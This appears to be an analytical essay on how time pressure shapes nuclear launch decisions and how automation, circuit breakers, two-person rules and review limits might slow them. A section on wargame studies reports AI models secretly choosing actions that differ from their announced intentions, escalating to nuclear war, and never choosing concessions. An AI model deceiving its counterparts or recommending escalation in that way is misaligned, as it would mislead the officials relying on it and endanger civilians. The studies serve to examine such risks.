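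In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a page accompanying an interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. An earlier news report, reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, suggests a higher rate. In it, Kütt said that most people "picked an escalatory option" and very few decided not to respond. The two statements may refer to different groups of participants.

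Weiner's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* describes an experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that a president might not decide in the rational way that American policy assumes. However, the participants were students and officials wearing headsets, who knew that nobody would die. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and participant interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, but most public accounts of the findings come from talks and interviews, which makes the findings hard to evaluate.

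The project suggests that a warning about uncertainty isn't enough to stop many people from launching when the whole procedure is about choosing a response. The reported results don't show that more time would make people less likely to launch. Showing that would require comparing people who had seven minutes with people who had, say, an hour.

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports a related survey by Weiner, in which more people declined to launch when the list of options included "don't launch" than when it offered only different strikes. Some of them would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Presidents can always refuse to launch, but Weiner thinks this may not occur to them in a crisis. Adding the option to the briefing would take a few seconds and could help even if the deadline stayed the same.

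### Where the deadline comes from

A state has to fire before enemy warheads land only if they would destroy something it needs to retaliate. For the United States, that mainly means missiles in silos and the command posts that would send the launch order.

The deadline exists partly because sensors improved. According to the National Security Archive, White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles "before they are destroyed." The first radars gave about fifteen minutes' warning, and satellites now detect a launch within a minute or so. Without warning, a president could only respond after the attack. The additional warning gave leaders more time to decide, but it also made launch on warning practical.

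A survivable force is one whose nuclear weapons and means of command would still be usable after an enemy's first strike. The main American example is submarines at sea, which an enemy can't easily find. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that most American nuclear weapons are on submarines and argues that deterrence therefore no longer requires launching land-based missiles quickly. Blair's timeline supports this argument, since in it the submarines don't begin to fire until after Russian warheads land.

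Suppose a state has 400 warheads in silos and an attack would destroy 95% of them. If those are its only warheads, it will have 20 left, so by waiting it could lose almost all its ability to retaliate. If it has another 600 on submarines at sea, it will have 620 left. An enemy that expects retaliation from 620 warheads has little more reason to attack than one that expects it from 1,000.

The decision can be written as a threshold. Let *q* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the harm done by launching on a false alarm, and *W* the extra harm done by waiting if the attack is real. Launching is the better choice only if

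*q* > *F* / (*F* + *W*).

If waiting would do as much harm as a mistaken launch, the threshold is 50%, and two sensors that agree, with *q* at 99%, would justify launching. If survivable forces make *F* a thousand times as large as *W*, the threshold rises to 99.9%, and a leader with the same evidence should wait even though the warning is almost certainly correct.

*W* may not be negligible, because a prompt launch could destroy weapons that the enemy would otherwise fire later. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, write that all nuclear powers recognise the importance of being able to retaliate after an attack. They also expect leaders with more time to deliberate more. This is plausible and supports premise 5, but they assume it without testing it.

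### The case for keeping launch on warning

Supporters of launch on warning mostly argue from deterrence. According to the Congressional Research Service, American doctrine in the Cold War held that the country had to be able to retaliate even after a massive attack with little warning. If an enemy thinks the silos might be empty when its warheads arrive, it has less reason to attack them. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to a possible Soviet submarine missile threat to the silos, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

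Submarines largely answer this argument, since an attack on the silos would leave them untouched. But an enemy might one day find a way to track submarines, and a state that had given up every other option would then be vulnerable. That risk is a reason to keep a variety of weapons, and perhaps the ability to launch quickly, but it doesn't justify expecting a president to launch in response to a warning. A critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but argued that policy shouldn't require it.

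The threat to command is a better argument for speed. Submarines are useless for retaliation if nobody can send them an order. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from enemy submarines could destroy many command posts and ground sensors, leaving the country dependent mainly on aircraft that had taken off in time. A president who waits might therefore be killed or lose the ability to respond.

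But launch on warning is a poor solution to that problem, because the attacks that most threaten command leave the least time to launch. A submarine missile with a fifteen-minute flight could reach Washington before the president finished deliberating, and a cruise missile might arrive without warning. Airborne command posts and a clear line of succession would help in these cases and would also let a leader wait. An automated "dead hand" is also meant to address the loss of command, but it has the dangers already described.

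In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Peter Huessy, a supporter of land-based missiles, cites the senators' findings to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. Hart and Goldwater did conclude that the country had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Brown also told Carter in 1980 that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data, according to Time. However, the National Security Archive quotes him as calling the situation "very serious" after three incidents in May and June.

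I think the record supports the view that no single computer fault was likely to cause a launch. It is weaker evidence about a convincing false alarm during a crisis, because none of the American alarms combined the two. Four threat assessment conferences in eight months also suggest that serious ambiguity was fairly common at the time. Better equipment may have made it rarer since. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how engineers are working on AI that could help rule out false missile tracks.

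### Making weapons slower to fire

A president could remove much of the deadline by deciding never to launch on warning. This would need no new equipment, and the missiles could stay ready to fire. But a rival couldn't verify the decision, and the president could reverse it under pressure during an alarm. Orders and exercises that assume the president will wait would make a reversal less likely.

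De-alerting goes further by making weapons physically slower to fire. Crews could store warheads away from their missiles, or remove a part that takes hours to put back. An alarm that lasted 33 minutes could not then lead to a launch from those silos. New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch* quotes George W. Bush calling high-alert status an "unnecessary vestige of the Cold War" during the 2000 campaign, but neither he nor later presidents ended it.

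The usual objection to taking weapons off alert is that states would put them back on alert in a crisis, and this could become a race. Suppose two states each need 24 hours to ready their missiles. One starts, and the other notices six hours later and starts too. The first state will be able to fire six hours before the second. Each therefore has a reason to start early, and each may read the other's preparations as a plan to attack. Precautionary preparations could then make war more likely.

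Lengthening the process from 24 hours to a week wouldn't fix this, because the dangerous period depends on how much of a head start one side gets. Inspectors or sensors that revealed the preparations within an hour would cut that period from six hours to one. Survivable forces would help more. If the slower state has submarines ready at sea, it can still retaliate after an attack, so its rival gains little from a six-hour lead.

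The objection is therefore strong against taking every weapon off alert but much weaker against taking only silo missiles off alert while submarines stay ready. A state that keeps most of its submarines in port would have more to fear from such a race than the United States would. Even a day-long race gives governments time to talk to each other and check what they are seeing, which a seven-minute decision doesn't.

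The Japan Times (2017) reported that some strategists would remove the silos altogether. Without land-based missiles, a president would no longer face pressure to use them before losing them, and a race to put them back on alert couldn't happen. The country would depend more on its submarines and bombers, and its command posts would still be vulnerable.

Bombers already let leaders protect weapons without committing to use them, whereas a missile can't be called back after launch. When SAC's crews started their engines in June 1980, they were preparing to escape an attack, and they would have needed further orders from senior leaders to go on to targets. The sight of bombers taking off can still alarm a rival, so this way of buying time works better if the rival has survivable forces and can wait too.

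## Whether automation can give decision-makers more time

Survivable forces give leaders more time by making the deadline later. Software might instead shorten the work that comes before the decision. In Blair's timeline, a president gets about seven minutes because detection, assessment, phone calls and a briefing have already taken ten. If software cut those ten minutes to five, the president would have about twelve. For a decision that needs thirty minutes, time pressure would fall from 0.77 to 0.60.

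US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, hopes AI can give decision-makers more time. Its commander in 2024, General Cotton, said that AI can give leaders more "decision space" but that a human decision must stay in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Admiral Correll has since agreed, saying that AI won't replace people for key decisions but can flag signs of change long before an analyst would spot them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology.

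Detecting a threat earlier could give decision-makers far more time than briefing them faster. In the Cuban missile crisis, the deadline depended on when the Soviet missiles would become operational, so if American analysts had found them a day earlier, President Kennedy would have had another day to deliberate.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of CNAS write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient, but that it often lacks the context a person would use and people may trust it too much. Much also depends on how the software words its reports. If it detects that a missile is being fueled, it could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch." An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more information, while "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion.

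Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Strategic Command's position is therefore mostly a forecast, and there is little public experience to test it against.

### Faster warnings and better warnings

A warning that arrives sooner is no more likely to be true. In the earlier illustration, an alarm from one sensor meant a real attack only 9% of the time, and that figure would be the same if the alarm reached the president three minutes earlier.

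Some uses of AI would improve the warning itself. Agahi describes software that could compare the heat from a suspected launch with the heat from known missiles, or recognise readings that suggest a broken sensor. Software of the second kind might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980. Suppose it removed 90% of the false alarms in the illustration and mistakenly removed 1% of the real ones. That would leave about 980 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm would mean an attack about half the time. A president would probably gain more from this improvement than from a few extra minutes. But engineers can test the software only on past false alarms and test launches, not on a real attack, so they can't be sure it would remove only 1% of the real alarms.

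### The Soviet system for waiting

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or *Mertvaya Ruka* ("Dead Hand"), which some of the people involved describe as a way to give leaders time. Soviet forces deployed it within two years of Petrov's false alarm, according to a book extract in Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how the system worked. Officials had to switch it on, which they would do only in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions. If it detected any, it tried to contact political and military leaders. According to Scharre and Depp, if nobody replied, the authority to launch passed to a fairly junior officer on duty, so a person still had to act.

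Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake." Leaders who received an ambiguous radar warning could turn the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be geese, Perimeter would stand down. If it was an attack, retaliation would follow even if the leaders were dead. This let them wait for proof, since explosions on Soviet soil are much easier to confirm than distant launches. Another source, Zheleznyakov, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads," in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

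The logic is sound but limited. The earlier formula for the launch threshold implies that a leader who loses less by waiting should demand stronger evidence before launching. If Perimeter reduced the extra harm of waiting to a hundredth of the harm of a mistaken launch, the leader would need to be 99% sure that the attack was real.

Blair (1993) gave a darker account, calling Perimeter a doomsday system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were killed. Blair wrote that the Soviet Union had exercised it on 13 November 1984 by firing two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. Later accounts include the officer in the bunker, but they rely heavily on Yarynich.

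The claim that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders comes from participants who spoke about it decades later and may have wanted to make their work look good. The system's secrecy gives the claim some support, because Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders in secret, but a government that wanted it to deter the Americans should have told them about it. However, the Soviet Union kept most military matters secret anyway. Records of a leader switching Perimeter on and then choosing to wait would be much better evidence.

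Perimeter also created a new way for a war to start by accident. Suppose during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly indicate an attack, a 1 in 100 chance that communications are down, and a 1 in 2 chance that the officer then launches. If the sensor and communications failures are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 200,000. But an accidental explosion at a weapons depot near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut communications at the same time. If communications failed in half of false alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch would be 1 in 4,000, fifty times higher.

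Scharre and Depp note that Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018. They want the United States to rule out building one and to strengthen its retaliatory forces instead. That seems right for a country that can keep submarines at sea, because submarines also let leaders wait, without a launch procedure that begins when the leaders stop answering.

### What happens to the saved minutes

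A commander who saves five minutes can use them for checking or can fire five minutes sooner, and the competition described earlier favours firing sooner. Annett wants the Pentagon to recognise "decision-space" as a domain of warfare, which means something armed forces fight over, whereas Strategic Command's nearly identical phrase suggests room to think.

The war with Iran gives some idea of how militaries use the time that automation saves. Maven made planning a strike much faster, but at least in the attack on the school in Minab, the time saved doesn't seem to have gone into a more careful review.

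Rivals can also cancel out the time that better software saves by moving missiles closer or building faster ones. They may do so even if the software doesn't work, because they are responding to what they think it can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect how much risk countries will take in adding AI to nuclear systems. Early-warning satellites are a discouraging precedent, since they gave decision-makers more warning time but also made launch on warning practical.

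### When the saving lasts

Leaders are most likely to keep the extra time automation gives them if nobody can easily move the deadline and people can check the software's output independently. A flood forecast meets both conditions, because the river doesn't respond to the forecast and engineers can read the gauges themselves.

The Cipher Brief presents the second condition as a dilemma. If people redo the machine's work, there was little point in using the machine, and if they don't, there is little point in involving them. But some results are much quicker to check than to produce. Suppose software compares old and new photographs of 1,000 targets and flags 12 as changed. An analyst who needs five minutes per pair can check those 12 in an hour.

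Checking that the software was right not to flag the other 988 sites would take 82 hours. The analyst could instead check a random 50 of them in about four hours. If none of those had changed, the analyst could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the unflagged sites had changed, but that could still be more than fifty sites. The software therefore saves a lot of time in finding errors but much less in ruling them out.

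A warning of nuclear attack meets the first condition fairly well in the short run, because a missile's flight time is fixed once it is in the air. It meets the second less well, because ground radars can't detect the missiles until ten to fifteen minutes after launch, however fast the software is. The five minutes saved in the case described at the start of this section would therefore give the president more time when only the satellite warning is available. That time would still be useful for getting advisers on the line before the radar report arrives, provided the president doesn't launch before then.

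### Exercising judgement in advance

Michael Santoro, a management professor, rejects the conflict between speed and oversight in a different way. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that hurried people check badly and shouldn't be relied on to do it. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or a drone then spot one. It may be carrying explosives or be harmless. Operators judge it by cues such as its movements, its timing and whether it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the person is relying on an intuition that stress and fatigue may distort.

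Anyone deciding which vans to strike also has to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass and 20 carry explosives. With one setting, the system would hit 18 of those 20 and 49 harmless vans, while a stricter setting would hit 12 of the 20 and 5 harmless vans. The first setting stops six more attacks but hits 44 more harmless vans, so it is better only if a missed attack does more than about seven times as much harm as a strike on a harmless van. Commanders and lawyers can spend weeks before a war debating how to weigh these harms, but a soldier with ten seconds to decide can't, and different soldiers might apply different standards.

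Hill and Gerras (2026), of the Army War College, predict that when machines send officers decisions too fast, the officers will approve recommendations in batches, accept them without scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that it handles more decisions by itself. They compare them to Lucy and Ethel in *I Love Lucy*, who hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes when a factory conveyor belt moves too fast for them. Approving recommendations in batches can let errors through. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error.

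The prediction that officers will accept recommendations too readily fits the alien puzzles and the reports about Lavender. Hill and Gerras give no real case of officers secretly changing the settings, though it is easy to imagine. They conjecture that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might even make more compassionate choices than an officer aided by AI. They also assume that nobody can slow the pace of decisions. This may be true when missiles are approaching, but Lavender's reviewers hurried because their superiors wanted more targets.

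### Cases that designers miss

One objection is that designers can't foresee everything. Petrov rejected a warning partly because five missiles seemed too few to start a nuclear war, and the Soviet warning system evidently wasn't designed to take that into account. Santoro answers that if a case is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better.

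This answer works when the person and the model have the same information, as they might with the van. Santoro's criticism concerns the operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses." Petrov had more, because he had an idea of how a nuclear war would begin and he distrusted the satellites. A designer could now add a rule about small attacks, but the next false alarm may be unusual in some other way. People are therefore most useful as a check when they have information the machine lacks.

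Designers also need many cases to calibrate a system. An army may encounter thousands of vans, so engineers can measure how often the model was wrong about them, but they can't do this for the start of a nuclear war. A design mistake is also repeated everywhere the system is used, while fifty officers would make different mistakes. Designers may also be rushed. Under the Secretary of War's orders to deploy new models within 30 days of release, they would have only a month of testing to make some of the judgements that Santoro wants to move out of battle.

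Santoro would keep operators, but have them watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong instead of approving each strike. Scharre and Depp think it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly spot a problem and take control. Monitors also need to see several errors before they can recognize a pattern, and a strategic decision may go wrong only once. The case for judging in advance is therefore strongest for frequent, familiar decisions, such as whether to shoot down a missile heading for a ship, and much weaker for deciding whether a war has begun.

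### How AI models behave near a deadline

If officials let AI models draw up options or act, it matters whether the models' choices change as a deadline approaches. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested this with 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the crises had a stated deadline.

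| Wins against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, though the models saw only verbal descriptions, not the scores. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude's was about 850 in both. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

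All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose actions scored at 725 and 950, and a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme than the model intended escalated them to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

In the games with deadlines, the models knew which turn would be the last but didn't have less time to think, so this wasn't time pressure in the sense used so far. Payne's scoring also gave territory to the side that escalated more, and the game ended before either side faced the consequences, so a losing player had little reason to hold back on the final turn. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike, which might lead to escalation by themselves. Payne acknowledges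 that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Running the same story with and without a final turn would separate them. The results are moderate evidence that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, and weak evidence that the deadline caused the difference in behaviour.

Newer studies haven't settled the question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. They added sentences saying the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option, but they didn't vary deadlines. The sentences about a nuclear strike significantly increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use for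 three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a single decision in the tenth round of a crisis and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Every model in the benchmark chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation, while 95% of Payne's games included at least tactical nuclear use. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so if each player had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest may come from Payne's scoring, or from how the two sides respond to each other over many turns.

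OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Payne and Jensen's team ran their tests, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The benchmark does suggest asking a model the same question several times as a precaution. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the five answers were identical for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks once would miss this variation, but software can repeat the question in seconds and show how much the answers differ. Agreement wouldn't show that the advice is good, however. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

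## Ways to slow a decision and the checks they make room for

Some checks take seconds, such as asking a model the same question five times, but most take longer. Extra time improves a decision only if new evidence arrives while people wait, someone is able to interpret it and free to refuse, and waiting does less harm than the error it may prevent.

A simple rule combines them. Let *e* be the chance that the proposed action is a mistake, *c* the chance that waiting leads someone to catch and stop the mistake, and *H* the harm it would do. *D* is the average harm from waiting, including any correct actions that a checker wrongly stops. Waiting is worthwhile if

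*e* × *c* × *H* > *D*.

The first three conditions determine *c*. Suppose the evidence has an 80% chance of arriving in time, the reviewer has an 80% chance of reading it correctly, and commanders have an 80% chance of heeding a refusal. Then *c* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If 5% of proposals are mistakes, waiting is worthwhile if it does less than about 2.6% as much harm as a mistake would. But if commanders ignore every refusal, *c* is zero and waiting does harm without preventing any mistakes.

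### A missile, a ship and a network

All four conditions usually hold for the first few minutes after a president hears that missiles are on the way. Ground radars will soon provide data, officers know how to interpret it, and the president can decline to launch. After that, little new evidence arrives until the warheads land, so waiting longer makes sense only if the country has forces that can survive the attack. Other nuclear decisions allow much more time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes decision times ranging from minutes under launch on warning to days or weeks.

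A suspicious ship, like the Chinese one that American forces nearly boarded because of a chatbot's mistake, is an easier case. While a navy follows the ship, analysts can look for port records or photographs of its cargo being loaded. The third condition is the most likely to fail. Once planes are in the air, an analyst with doubts needs a quick way to reach someone who can call them back.

A network intrusion involves one fast decision and one slow one. If software detects someone copying files from a government server, it should disconnect the server at once. An hour of study would produce better evidence, but the intruder could have everything by then, and disconnecting a healthy server by mistake does little harm. Officials should take longer to decide whether to retaliate against the country that seems responsible, because investigators may need days to trace the intruder, and a mistake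 could start a conflict with the wrong government. Waiting does much less harm once the server is offline.

### Automatic pauses

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity that crosses a threshold, so that people can review it before it resumes. Most experience with circuit breakers comes from financial markets.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' account of what followed. The company's software aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

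The software pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six index points. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through. The exchange then sets a new price by auction, as it does every morning. When E-mini trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the company was praising its own system, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause.

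Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so much of the new buying probably came from software or from people who had already decided what they would pay. The auction was therefore more of a check than anyone's judgement. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

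The pause also covered only one market. While the E-mini recovered, trades in more than 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, explained that many trading firms had their own pauses, which began at different times. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but together these pauses left sellers without buyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, where Berman worked, then approved a trial of a shared pause for any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes.

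China's circuit breaker worked much worse. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the main share index halted the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached the limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., the second about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night, saying it had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from a Bank of Finland institute.

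The likely reason is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it begins and so bring it closer. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, tested this with second-by-second data on share index futures. As the index neared a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, and traders' demand for immediate trades rose without a matching rise in the supply of orders. Nearing the same levels had no such effect in a comparison period without the rule. However, the ordinary price trend and volatility didn't change near the limits, and earlier studies of other markets have had conflicting results on whether the effect exists.

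Four trading days are also very little evidence. BOFIT points out that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors another reason to sell. The limits were low, too, and would have halted trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone.

The two designs gave traders different reasons to hurry. A trader who fails to sell before a five-second pause loses almost nothing, while one who fails to sell before the market closes has to wait until the next day. The Chinese limits also depended on an index that everyone could watch, so traders could see a halt coming. A pause should therefore be short, be hard to predict, or do little harm to the people it catches.

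In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, an American army officer, and two colleagues propose a similar device for war. It would measure escalation by, for example, the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, AI systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. A treaty would require every state to build the device into its AI systems, because war has no central exchange that can stop everyone at once.

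Brown and colleagues recognise that an aggressor might seize what it wanted while staying below the threshold. They would design the measure to catch subtler attacks and let defenders respond in proportion. China's experience suggests that a threshold also gives a commander who sees it approaching a reason to fire first.

They also write that investigators found high-frequency trading algorithms to be the main drivers of the 2010 crash. Berman, who took part in the investigation, said these traders joined in the selling, but the analysis didn't support the view that they directly caused the crash. The original sell order had no limit on price or time, and Berman thought this let it run much faster than anyone might have expected. Armed forces can impose that kind of limit on their own systems without a treaty. For instance, a commander could require a group of drones to stop and report after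 its third strike.

### Confirmation from an independent source

A commander can also forbid any irreversible action based on a single source. Staff then have to find a second source and compare the two. This delays the decision until the second source reports, which may take seconds for a radar or a day for a new satellite photograph.

Requiring two sources to confirm a threat also blocks some justified responses. If each source detects 99% of real threats, commanders can respond to 98% of them. If the second source detects only 70%, the rule blocks about 31% of justified responses. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance whether to treat the lack of a detection by the second source as a sign that there is no threat or as inconclusive.

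The rule fails when both sources have the same origin. In the earlier illustration with two nuclear sensors, agreement meant far less when the same cause could fool both. AI may make this problem more common, because three reports from three offices can all depend on one model's analysis of one image. Staff can guard against this by recording where each claim first came from, which takes little time if they do it while writing the report.

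Confirming information can shorten a delay as well as cause one. During the 2010 crash, traders told Berman's colleagues that prices were moving so fast they suspected the data were faulty. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and many didn't want to trade even if the data were right. Berman calculated that $25 million of buying could have stopped the fall in Procter & Gamble's shares at 23%, but it reached 36%. A trusted second source might have resolved some traders' doubts and helped them return to the market sooner.

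### Two-person rules

Under a two-person rule, nobody can act alone. The best-known test of the idea came on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired alongside it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, seems to have thought that war had begun. In accounts collected by the National Security Archive, other submariners say he ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

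A signalling officer was blocking the stairway, so Savitsky, the captain, couldn't get below at once. In those few moments Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called him back. Two other officers would have had to confirm an order to launch, according to an account from the National Security Archive, but Savitsky's order never even reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

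The case is therefore better evidence for a few seconds' delay, and for a colleague who can see the situation and is senior enough to speak up, than for a formal rule. The details are also uncertain, because none of the people who described the torpedo order saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did see it, but in a 1997 talk he avoided both the nuclear question and his own part.

Two people are a weaker check than they seem if one follows the other. Suppose each would miss half of all errors. If they judge independently, a quarter of errors get past both. If the second person simply agrees with the first 60% of the time and judges independently otherwise, 40% get through. The organisation then pays two trained people on every shift for a check only slightly better than one person. Two people looking at the same faulty screen may also miss the same errors. Having the second person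 write down a view before hearing the first person's can partly reduce the tendency to follow.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's advice

The same remedy can work between a person and a machine. Psychologists call it a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

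In the puzzles about alien patients, hurried people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed 44% of its poor recommendations, compared with 59% among those who didn't answer first. They also took longer, at 55 seconds per alien instead of 41. Since 40% of the recommendations were poor, answering first would prevent about six bad acceptances in every 100 cases. It would add 23 minutes in total, or roughly four minutes for each bad acceptance prevented. That delay would be well worth it when choosing targets for air strikes, but perhaps not when sorting routine messages.

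The average score barely changed, at 0.76 compared with 0.74, so the main benefit is that people rely less on the AI when it is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's advice mainly helped participants who tended to follow it. On hard puzzles, those participants scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they didn't. The rest did about as well either way, and were faster when they saw the advice at the start.

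Results in other settings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. People who don't much enjoy effortful thinking benefited least. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing methods made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts. The methods that reduce overreliance most also tend to frustrate people, so hurried staff may write down any answer to see the machine's.

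This method also works only if the person can form a view without the machine. An air defence officer can read an aircraft's altitude and speed before seeing how the software has classified it, but an analyst looking for one changed building in a thousand photographs can't make a useful first guess about each. The software could show the analyst its reasons instead, but this helps only if they make checking easier. Across five studies that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

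### Limits on cases per reviewer

When commanders ask for too many approvals, reviewers have little time for each. A limit on the number of approvals avoids this if it is based on how long a proper review takes. If a review takes 30 minutes, one person can do 16 in an eight-hour shift, and five people can do 80. If software proposes 100 targets a day, the remaining 20 must wait or be dropped.

This gives reviewers time to open the files behind a recommendation, and there is some evidence that they would use it well. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people who had more time for a task followed the AI's suggestion less closely and used more of their own knowledge.

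A backlog that grows by 20 cases a day reaches 600 in a month, and commanders will want to clear it. One way is to spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. Five reviewers with 2,400 minutes a day between them could spend 15 minutes on each of 80 easy cases and an hour on each of 20 hard ones. But this works only if someone can tell which cases are hard, and a school that an old database lists as part of a military base might look easy.

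A limit is also easy to evade. A commander can bring in untrained reviewers or redefine a proper review as one that takes five minutes. The evasion would at least be visible if the organisation published the standard internally and required a named officer to approve any change to it.

### Reversible first steps

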